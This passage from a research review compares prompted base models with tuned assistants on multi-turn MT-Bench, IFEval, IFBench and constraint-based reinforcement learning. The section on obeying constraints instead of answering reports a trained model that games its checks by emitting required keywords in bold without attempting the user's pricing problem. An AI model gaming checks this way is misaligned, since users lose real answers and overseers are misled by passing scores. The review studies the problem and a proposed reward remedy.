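| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.31 | 7.73 | −2.42 | −1.64 | −0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.86 | 6.39 | −0.53 | −1.63 | −0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 5.55 | 7.21 | −1.66 | −1.44 | −0.85 |
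| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.14 | 8.25 | −1.11 | −1.14 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 5.04 | 9.03 | −3.99 | −2.92 | +0.07 |

The average lead of the assistants is

$$\frac{2.00 + 0.42 + 2.77 + 3.42 + 2.42 + 0.53 + 1.66 + 1.11 + 3.99}{9} = \frac{18.32}{9} \approx 2.04$$

Follow-ups are harder for nearly every model. The assistants lose 0.63 points on average from the first turn to the second, and the prompted base models lose 1.82.

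The GPT-4 pair has the widest gap. GPT-4-Base drops from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second, while GPT-4 stays at about 9. Without this pair, the average gap still grows from 0.82 on the first turn to 1.79 on the second. Weak first answers can't fully explain the second-turn gap, because Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored slightly higher than their assistants on the first turn but lower on the second.

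A lack of knowledge is an even less likely explanation. GPT-4-Base scored well below Llama-2-70B on follow-ups, although it is the more capable model and did better on the opening questions. In the humanities category, it averaged 5.93 over both turns, compared with 8.08 for Llama-2-7B with the same prompt. GPT-4-Base surely knows more about the humanities than a model with 7 billion parameters, so something must have gone wrong in how it continued these conversations, though the scores alone don't show what.

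The drop extends beyond these nine models. AI2 lists scores for both turns for eleven base models prompted with URIAL, including models from the Gemma, Yi and OLMo families. All eleven score lower on the second turn, by 1.00 to 2.38 points. GPT-3.5, a tuned assistant on the same list, drops by 0.26 points.

Huang and colleagues also found the prompted base models behind at every size of Llama 2. Their second-turn scores were:

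| Model | Bare base | Base with URIAL | Best variant from the earlier tests | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.74 | 2.31 | 2.16 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.05 | 2.78 | 2.66 | 5.05 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.88 | 4.34 | 4.91 | 5.98 |

The 7-billion-parameter chat model beats the 70-billion-parameter base model with standard URIAL. The gap between chat and base models of the same size widens most at 70 billion parameters, from 0.31 points on the first turn to 1.64 on the second. At the smaller sizes, the gap is already about 2 points on the first turn and grows by less than half a point, possibly because the base models' scores are so close to the minimum of 1 that they have little room to fall.

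The two studies report considerably different scores for Llama-2-70B with URIAL, 6.61 and 4.34. They used different versions of the prompt and probably different decoding settings, but the cause of the difference is unclear. Both studies show a gap in the same direction, but neither gives a reliable figure for its size in this model.

### Single-turn demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues suspected that prompted base models do badly on follow-ups because URIAL contains no example of one. They had scores with and without the three demonstrations for two models, and these fit the suspicion:

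| Model and prompt | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, no demonstrations | 6.52 | 5.68 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no demonstrations | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |

URIAL improves the opening answers but leaves the follow-ups about the same. For Mistral, this fully explains why the gap with URIAL is wider on the second turn, since without demonstrations the base model trails its assistant by 1.54 points on the first turn and 1.53 on the second. Llama-3.1-8B falls further behind on the second turn even without demonstrations, with gaps of 2.02 and 2.56 points.

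Adding more single-turn demonstrations lowers second-turn scores further. The tests used up to 50 SkillMix examples with Mistral and up to 250 with Llama. First-turn scores rose until about 20 or 30 examples and then levelled off, while second-turn scores kept falling and ended up below those of the base models without demonstrations. Each added example of a single exchange makes it more likely, given the prompt, that the next query also stands alone.

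The full URIAL prompt also lowers the second-turn score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a tuned assistant that certainly can handle follow-ups. It scored 7.18 with no added prompt, 7.15 with URIAL's rules alone and 6.48 with the full prompt. Its first-turn score fell by only half as much. The demonstrations must therefore be interfering with an ability the model already has. When both versions of Mistral are given the URIAL prompt, the second-turn gap is 0.93 points instead of 1.66. Interference therefore explains a good part of the gap, but the assistant still scores higher than the base model with the same misleading prompt.

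The repetition penalty, which Zhao and colleagues applied only to base models, may be another handicap. It is sensible on an opening question, but rewriting a blog post requires reusing many of its words. The researchers didn't test the penalty's effect on follow-ups. It probably isn't the main cause, because better demonstrations helped a great deal while the penalty stayed in place.

### Demonstrations with two turns

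If the prompt lacks an example of a follow-up, the obvious remedy is to add one. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single exchange and asked it to write a follow-up question and an answer. They extended URIAL's three demonstrations in this way, and in other prompts they kept the original three and added three or six two-turn examples made from SkillMix. Some prompts also had a separation tag, a line announcing that a group of single-turn or multi-turn examples follows. The results, with the official assistants for comparison, were:

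| Prompt | Mistral, turn 1 | Mistral, turn 2 | Llama, turn 1 | Llama, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL extended to two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| The same with separation tags | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and six two-turn examples | 7.18 | 5.89 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| The same with separation tags | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
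| Tuned assistant | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

According to the text, GPT-4o wrote only the demonstrations, but the caption of the original table says that it generated the second-turn answers "for all methods", which could mean that it answered the test questions in place of the base models. The scores support the text's description. Ordinary URIAL has the same scores, 5.55 and 5.31, that the two base models have in the main comparison, and GPT-4o would be unlikely to score so low.

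Two-turn demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to as high as 6.71, which is 1.40 points above its score with URIAL and closes 58% of the 2.42-point gap. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained at most 0.76 points, or 46% of its gap, and simply extending URIAL to two turns barely changed its score. Six examples were no better than three for either model.

The best prompt, which contained three tagged two-turn examples, also removed the base models' extra loss on follow-ups. Base Llama dropped 0.51 points from the first turn to the second, compared with 0.54 for its assistant. Base Mistral dropped 0.89, compared with 0.85 for its assistant. Both base models still scored about a point below their assistants on both turns, so the remaining gap seems to be general rather than specific to conversation.

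This is good evidence that the missing example was a large part of the problem, with some reservations. The best prompt was chosen from five by its score on the same 80 questions. The tags also had an inconsistent effect, raising Mistral's score by 0.43 points with three examples but lowering it by 0.11 with six. Zhao and colleagues tried two-turn demonstrations only on these two small models, so it is unknown whether they would prevent the drops in GPT-4-Base and Llama-3-70B, which were the largest.

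### Whether base models use the history

A model that can rewrite its own earlier answer is using the conversation history. But some MT-Bench follow-ups may be answerable without much of that history, and a judge's score doesn't show whether the model used it. Repeated games give more direct evidence, because a player's later moves usually depend on how the other player has behaved.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with assistants from the same developers at predicting 10,050 decisions that people made in five games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends products of varying quality over 20 rounds, and a buyer decides each time whether to believe the recommendation. The other games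 were a price negotiation and ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

The models didn't play or write anything. The researchers gave each model the rules and the dialogue up to a human's decision, then looked at the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The prediction is

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{\sum_d p(d)}$$

where $d$ runs over the tokens for the available decisions. If "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6. For each pair, the winner is the model whose predictions correlate better with what people did. The researchers left out pairs in which either model gave the decision tokens too little probability, or in which both models predicted poorly. The wins, with the base models' first, were:

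| Game | All rounds | Round one | Round two onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81–13 | not analysed | not analysed |

Overall, the base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The assistants were ahead in the first round, when there was no history, but the base models overtook them as soon as there was some. Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage, because they still won by about five to one when both models received plain text and when both received the assistant's chat format.

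These are relative results, so they don't show that base models make better use of a history in general. Shapira and colleagues think post-training pushes predictions towards behaviour that people approve of or that textbooks recommend. An assistant might follow the history well and still underestimate how often a cheated player retaliates. But base models probably couldn't predict later rounds this well without using the earlier ones.

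The base models in the study also depended heavily on format. Every prompt ended partway through a structured record, just before the decision. When the researchers used a looser ending, the share of probability that the base models gave to the decision tokens fell from about 90% to below 10%. The base models needed a clear sign of what kind of text came next, much as they do on MT-Bench follow-ups. Predicting one word is still a much smaller task than writing a helpful reply, so these results can't show that base models would converse well with the right prompt.

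### Thirty dialogues in training

A 2023 experiment suggests that very little training can improve a model's conversation. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 single exchanges and no dialogues. It referred back to earlier turns surprisingly well, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

They then collected 30 dialogues. They wrote ten themselves and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After fine-tuning the base model again on all 1,030 examples, they repeated the ten conversations from the same starting prompts:

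| | 1,000 single exchanges | With 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

The new model was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three. In one, the user asked where an inventor would first take a time machine, then asked for the answer as a fictional essay. The first model repeated most of its answer about the Moon landing and added a confused passage about where the machine could go. The new model wrote a story set in ancient Egypt. But it later gave the story a title about ancient astronauts, and when the user objected that the story contained none, it defended the title.

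Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learned to converse in pretraining and that a little supervision brings out this ability. The size of the improvement supports this conclusion, since 30 dialogues can hardly teach a model much about language or the world. The conclusion also fits the result with two-turn demonstrations, where three examples in the prompt had a similar but smaller effect. But the test had only ten conversations, and because they were live, the two models didn't receive identical follow-ups.

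### Preference training on single exchanges

Later training can also weaken a model's conversation. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on multi-turn dialogues and then trained them on preferences between answers to single requests. In their own method, they add one layer near the input and train only that layer. When the model writes, it combines its predictions with and without the new layer. A setting $\lambda$ controls the strength: 0 gives the fine-tuned model, 1 gives the full effect of preference training, and higher values exaggerate it. The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-7B after one pass over the dialogues, and later repeated it with a second pass. With another Qwen model as the judge, the MT-Bench scores were:

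| $\lambda$ | One pass, turn 1 | One pass, turn 2 | Two passes, turn 1 | Two passes, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.60 | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 8.14 | 7.48 |
| 1.0 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 8.56 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 8.48 | 7.21 |
| 2.0 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 8.51 | 7.06 |

After one pass, stronger preference training keeps improving the first answers but makes the follow-ups much worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contains no conversations. The second pass removes most of the decline, which supports their explanation. Turning the preference layer off for the follow-up also helps. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 on the first turn and 0 on the second raises the second-turn score from 6.70 to 7.61.

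Preference data without conversations can harm follow-ups, but it usually didn't in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Ordinary preference training of the whole model, on the same single-turn data, raised the second-turn MT-Bench score of all four models by between 0.79 and 1.38 points. Their own method at normal strength lowered it only for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore narrower than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they write that all their MT-Bench results reveal a decline in the second round.

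### Tuned assistants in longer conversations

MT-Bench may also overstate the assistants' ability. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, point out that each of its turns poses a complete task that a judge can evaluate separately. Real users often start with a vague request and supply the details later. The researchers simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a language model playing the user reveal at most one piece per turn.

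One of the problems is about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The problem is easy when the user gives all of this at once, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour and so needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. An assistant that has received only the rate and the target might answer three hours, and would then have to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

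The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 assistants from 2024 and 2025 on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and elementary mathematics. Performance dropped by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. Assistants that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the drop came from spreading the pieces over several messages rather than from the splitting itself. It affected strong and weak models alike, and the two reasoning models in the test did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two pieces were enough to cause the drop.

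Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and measured the model's aptitude by its 90th percentile score, which is close to its best run. They measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and more than doubled unreliability. The assistants could often still solve the task, but they tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then keep relying on that solution.

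Repeating the user's information recovers part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when the instruction came in pieces. A final message restating every piece raised the average to 76.6, but the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. The same risk applies to a prompted base model, because its first answer is part of the document it continues, but the test included no base models.

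*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same kind of simulation to assistants that look up documents. The assistants attempted an answer in 44.2% of their turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%. Answering before they had the necessary details remained a risk.

Newer models degrade to different extents. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants that handle text and images can still use earlier evidence deep into a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94.0% of the answers it had got right at the start. On the benchmark's measure of degradation, it scored 3.4%, while the open model Qwen3-VL-30B scored 43.1% and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 98.1%. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of assistants that use tools, Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Some of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge doesn't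 receive the tool results from earlier requests and so can't always trace reused information to its source.

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, separate the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the task. They take a request from AlpacaEval and place up to seven related exchanges before it. The final request makes sense by itself, so the assistant can also answer it with no history. A judge then compares the two answers from the same assistant. If the conversation makes no difference, the answer given within it should win about half the time. The actual win rates included:

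| Assistant | Wins for the answer given in conversation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Nine of the ten assistants tested came out below 50%. The last request is complete and a strong model wrote the earlier answers for every assistant, so neither missing information nor the assistant's own earlier mistakes can explain this loss. Related but unnecessary history alone seems to make an answer slightly worse.

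Training on conversations reduces both kinds of loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduces the result with split instructions, finding drops of at least 31%, and recovers 75% to 100% of the gap through self-training, though the smallest model then did worse on complete requests. Graf and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B, which raised its win rate against its own single-turn answers from 30.1% to 42.9% but lowered its IFEval score from 81.3 to 76.7. When they instead added 20,000 conversations during preference training, the win rate rose from 35.0% to 44.2% and the IFEval score barely changed, at 82.8 compared with 82.6.

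## Instructions with explicit constraints

The MT-Bench follow-up about Hawaii tests both conversation and whether a model can follow a rule about the letter A that has nothing to do with writing a good travel post. Users also attach such rules to single requests, and the standard prompt doesn't help models follow them. On IFEval, URIAL made the two smaller Llama 2 models follow fewer constraints than they did with no prompt.

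### What a constraint measures

A helpfulness score combines many qualities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If a user asks for a cover letter of at most 200 words, a judge may well give a warm, orderly letter of 230 words an 8 out of 10. IFEval's program would fail the same letter for exceeding the limit, and the user couldn't fit it into a form that cuts off at 200 words.

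Many constraints also force a model to write differently from how it normally would, because ordinary good prose would break them. IFEval's 25 constraint types include avoiding commas, using only capital letters, answering entirely in JSON (a data format), and wrapping the answer in double quotation marks. One type requires the model to repeat the request word for word before answering, and another requires it to end with an exact phrase.

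Language-model judges can also give top scores to a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. A word count doesn't share this weakness. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) explains its choice of IFEval by citing earlier work that showed the problem on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

Meeting several constraints at once is harder than meeting one. If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.8$, the probability is 80% for one constraint and 33% for five. In practice, constraints interact. For example, a tight word limit leaves less room for required keywords. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random constraints to each base prompt. They then used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the wording, and checked the results by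 hand.

### Strict and loose scores in an example

Suppose the test had only two prompts, each with two constraints:

- **A poem in lowercase that contains the word "harbour".** The answer opens with the line "Hello! Here is your poem:" and continues with a lowercase poem about a harbour.
- **Packing tips in exactly three bullet points, without commas.** The answer has three bullet points, but the middle one contains a comma.

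Under strict scoring, the capital letters in the greeting break the lowercase rule. Loose scoring is also applied to the poem without its first line, which fixes that problem, but none of the loose-scoring edits removes the comma from the middle bullet point.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every constraint met | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Constraints met | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

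The average of the four scores is 43.75, although neither answer did everything the user asked. The loose check also runs separately for each constraint, so the poem would still pass both if "harbour" appeared only in the greeting, even though no single version of the poem would meet both.

### Llama 2 with and without the prompt

Huang and colleagues ran all 541 prompts on Llama 2. The averages of the four scores were:

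| Condition | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare base model | 26.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Standard URIAL | 20.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Best variant from the earlier tests | 18.7 | 22.6 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 21.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 27.4 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| Chat model with standing instructions | 37.7 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| Chat model | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

URIAL lowers the 7B model's score by 5.9 points and the 13B model's by 5.0, and makes no real difference at 70B. Yet the same prompt had clearly raised all three models' scores on MT-Bench's opening questions, so it improved the answers as rated by the judge without making them follow instructions any better.

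The "best variant" prompt was chosen for general quality and safety. At 7B and 13B, it does even worse on constraints than standard URIAL, so a prompt that works for ordinary requests may not work for constrained ones. At 70B, it gives the highest score of any prompted base model, but the 7B chat model still scores 7.6 points higher.

The chat models weren't good at following explicit constraints either. Llama-2-70B-chat met every constraint in 36.4% of prompts under strict scoring, whereas Zhou and colleagues had measured 76.9% for GPT-4 in November 2023.

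### Why demonstrations might lower compliance

A likely explanation is that the model imitates the style of the demonstrations. A model that closely copies URIAL's greetings and ordinary prose will break a rule against commas or a rule that the whole response must be JSON. None of the three queries contains such a constraint, so the prompt also has no example of an answer that departs from that style to obey one.

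Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation on IFEval. Their closest evidence comes from adding a refusal sentence, which changed the safety answers of the two smaller models but hardly affected those of the 70B model. The IFEval penalty follows the same pattern, which fits the idea that small models copy demonstrations more literally. The researchers never varied the demonstration queries, for example by including one with a word limit and an answer that keeps to it.

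Their strict and loose scores allow a rough check on one version of the explanation. If greetings and closing lines caused most of the failures, loose scoring should recover much of the loss. The percentages of prompts with every constraint met were:

| Condition | 7B strict | 7B loose | 13B strict | 13B loose | 70B strict | 70B loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare base model | 17.9 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 29.9 |
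| Standard URIAL | 14.2 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 29.2 |
| Best variant | 11.8 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 14.2 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 22.0 | 22.7 | 28.8 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Chat with standing instructions | 29.0 | 35.5 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Chat model | 29.8 | 40.5 | 32.7 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 43.6 |

At 7B and 13B, URIAL gains less than 4 points from loose scoring, and the bare base model gains more. Greetings that loose scoring can remove therefore explain few of the failures at these sizes. This check is imperfect because URIAL's greeting often shares a line with the start of the answer, so deleting that line also deletes content. URIAL's style could also cause failures throughout the answer, which editing the first or last line would not fix.

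Another possibility is that the bare base model's score is inflated. IFEval checks only the constraints, so a model that repeats the question can pass a keyword constraint, and one that rambles will easily reach a minimum of 400 words. If URIAL turns such output into real answers, the score may fall even though the responses have improved. Huang and colleagues didn't test this either, since they didn't grade the quality of the IFEval responses.

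A later experiment gives some idea of how high a model can score without much understanding. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, took an Olmo 3 7B model with random weights, and so no pretraining, and adapted it to IFEval with examples of constrained answers. At best, it met 26.6% of the constraints. Bare Llama-2-7B met 28.4% under strict scoring. The models and set-ups differ, and the random model had been adapted to the task, but a model can clearly score in the high twenties without giving useful answers.

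### Fine-tuning on ordinary examples

A small set of good general answers seems to have the same effect whether it is used for fine-tuning or put in the prompt. The models fine-tuned on LIMA score within 0.7 points of URIAL at every size. The long prompt itself is therefore unlikely to distract the model, since the LIMA models had no demonstrations before the query.

Alpaca's much larger set works better, especially at 70B. Under strict scoring, the 70B Alpaca model nearly ties the chat model by prompt (36.2% to 36.4%) and leads slightly by constraint (48.7% to 47.4%). The chat model's average is higher only because of the loose scores.

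LIMA and Alpaca differ in more than size, since people wrote LIMA's answers and GPT-4 wrote Alpaca's. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* offers a cleaner comparison, between models trained on a whole collection and models trained on a selected tenth of it. With the Alpaca data, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.8 on IFEval after training on everything and 42.4 after training on the best tenth, while Mistral-7B averaged 41.7 and 38.4. A judge still preferred the general answers of the models trained on that tenth. The researchers conclude that following constraints depends more on the data's coverage than on its quality. But they didn't report IFEval scores for a randomly chosen tenth, so the selection methods may have happened to discard examples with constraints.

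### Prompts for newer base models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also put examples of obeyed constraints in the prompt, which the 2024 study had not done. They used the base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. To make the examples, they had a reasoning model write ten answers to each of 15,000 constrained requests. They kept the answers that passed the program's checks and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. One kind of prompt contained as many of these as a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor could handle. The other was modelled on URIAL, with a description of the task and two examples.

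They describe the gains from such prompts as modest across their three tasks, which also included mathematics and translation. Training on the examples raised performance further. With the best method of any kind, the final pretrained version of Olmo 3 7B met 68.5% of the constraints. SmolLM3 reached 49.6% before post-training and 70.5% after. Post-training for both models had included IFEval-style exercises, so these assistants had already been trained on tasks similar to the test.

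This seems to be the only test from 2025 or 2026 of prompted base models on IFEval, and there appear to be none on benchmarks that combine more constraints. How these models would do as constraints are added is therefore an open question. FollowBench is an obvious candidate for testing this. As *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it starts from a plain instruction and adds one constraint at each level, so a researcher can find the level at which a model begins to fail. The constraints cover content, situation, style, format and examples, and a language model judges what a program can't check. FollowBench remains in use, for instance in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

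### Reinforcement learning from checkable constraints

If a program can check a constraint, developers can use the same program to train a model. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied this method in detail. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an ordinary request and append one or more constraints, avoiding pairs that contradict each other.
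2. Have the model write 16 responses.
3. Run a program for each constraint on every response and add up the rewards.
4. Adjust the weights so that responses with an above-average reward for that request become more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward for a response to a request with $n$ constraints is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the $i$-th check, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If a passed check counts as 1 and every multiplier and weight is 1, a response that meets three of four constraints earns 3. The method needs no model answers and no human preferences. Most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight processors.

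Pyatkin and colleagues started some runs from base models and others from tuned assistants. They tested the results on IFEval and on IFBench, their new benchmark, whose constraints didn't appear in training:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFBench before | IFEval after | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | – | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, an assistant built on it | 81.1 | 25.2 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
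| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | – | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 74.7 | 31.3 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | – | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 61.7 | 16.7 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

The researchers left the base models' starting scores blank because these models have no chat template, the fixed layout that marks the turns of a conversation. Huang and colleagues had scored base models on IFEval without one, so leaving the scores blank was a choice. Without starting scores, the table can't show how much the base models improved.

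After the same kind of training, base models with no earlier post-training trail the tuned starting points by only 1.3 to 4.1 points on IFEval and lead them by 2.0 to 9.5 points on IFBench. However, the base models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, with room for 10,240 tokens, while the standard setting for the other runs was 2,048. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the better results on new constraints, so the table isn't evidence that tuned assistants are worse starting points.

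This training doesn't turn a base model into a general assistant. The trained Qwen2.5 base model won 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Tülu won 21.3% after its own constraint training. The trained base model obeys the user's constraints, which a prompted base model may ignore even when it writes pleasant answers, but it rarely writes a competitive answer.

### Constraints outside the training set

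A high IFEval score may mean only that a model has practised the benchmark's 25 types of constraint. In mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. These require, for example, two statements for every question, words whose lengths are all prime numbers, or words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Tülu's starting scores were 81.1 on IFEval and 25.2 on IFBench, so little of its skill carried over to the new constraints.

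For training, Pyatkin and colleagues combined IFEval's constraint types with 29 others that overlap with neither benchmark. The model had therefore trained on the types behind its IFEval score of 92.2, so its 44.6 on IFBench is a better measure of general ability. That IFBench score is still a large gain on types absent from training. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, Tülu rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

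Variety in the training data affected how well the model followed constraints. The model did worse when the numbers in the training constraints came from a separate range from those in the test, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, than when the ranges matched. A wider training range that included the test values worked as well as the matching one or better. Training with up to five or six constraints per request also worked better than training with up to three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three. Leaving out all length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out those on capitalisation or format barely changed them.

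Large assistants still struggled to meet many constraints at once. On training prompts with up to five constraints, Llama 3.1 405B met all of them 21% of the time, and Qwen 72B, the best of five assistants, did so 26% of the time. Of the prompts the assistants got entirely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five.

A simple program can't check some constraints, such as a formal tone. *VerIF* (2025) combines program checks with a language model that judges the rest. The full method reached 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench, another constraint benchmark. Without the language model, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59.0%.

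High scores can also depend on a prompt's exact wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) varies IFEval prompts by rephrasing them or changing the task and constraints. The top-ranked model scored 92.1% on the original prompts and 71.0% on the measure that covers ten versions of each prompt. The lowest-ranked model's score fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

### Constraints that arrive later in a conversation

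IFBench also has a version in which the user makes a request, receives an answer, and only then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single requests, on such conversations, or on both:

| Training data | IFEval types, single | IFBench types, single | IFEval types, rewrite | IFBench types, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
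| Conversations | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Training only on conversations weakens performance on single requests. It helps with rewrites for IFEval's constraints but not for IFBench's, although the researchers conclude that it mostly improves the multi-turn version of IFBench. The mixture is the safest choice because it scores best or nearly best in three columns and has a small loss in the other.

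The Qwen2.5 base model did much worse at rewriting. After training on single requests, it scored 79.9 on single IFEval-type constraints but only 57.4 when the constraint came in a later turn. After training on the mixture, which included conversations, it scored 62.5 on rewriting, 27 points below the tuned model. Training on constraints therefore didn't remove most of the base model's disadvantage on later turns, even when conversations were included.

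### Obeying the constraint instead of answering

A model trained only to pass checks on the constraints can learn to neglect the request itself. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response had to include at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and keywords including "shoulder" and "physical". The model produced a long string of the required words, repeated in bold type, and did not attempt the problem.

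This was an extreme case, but answer quality also fell in general. When GPT-4.1 graded responses against the requests with the constraints removed, it gave Tülu higher marks before constraint training than after. Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model trained on preferences. For a response with constraint reward $V$ and reward-model score $S$, the final reward is

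$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \leq 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

A response earns the bonus only if it passes a check and reads like a good answer. With this reward, Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, and its IFEval score was 86.1, 5 points higher than before training. On IFBench it scored 30, compared with 44.6 under the pure constraint reward and about 25 before training, though Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight. Part of that loss may come from less training, since the mixed run was shorter, at 1,100 steps.

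## Mathematics and code

Programs can often check answers in mathematics and code, so these subjects are good places to look for abilities that only post-training supplies. In the mostly small models that researchers have tested, post-training mainly makes a correct answer more likely on the first attempt. Base models can solve many of the problems they usually get wrong if they have enough attempts. The 2024 scores may therefore overstate what base models lack, although Llama-3-70B with URIAL scores only a little over half as high as its tuned assistant in both subjects.

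### MT-Bench scores by category

Zhao and colleagues break down their MT-Bench scores into the eight categories, averaging both turns. For mathematics and coding they report:

| Model | Mathematics, base with URIAL | Mathematics, tuned | Coding, base with URIAL | Coding, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.65 | 2.95 |
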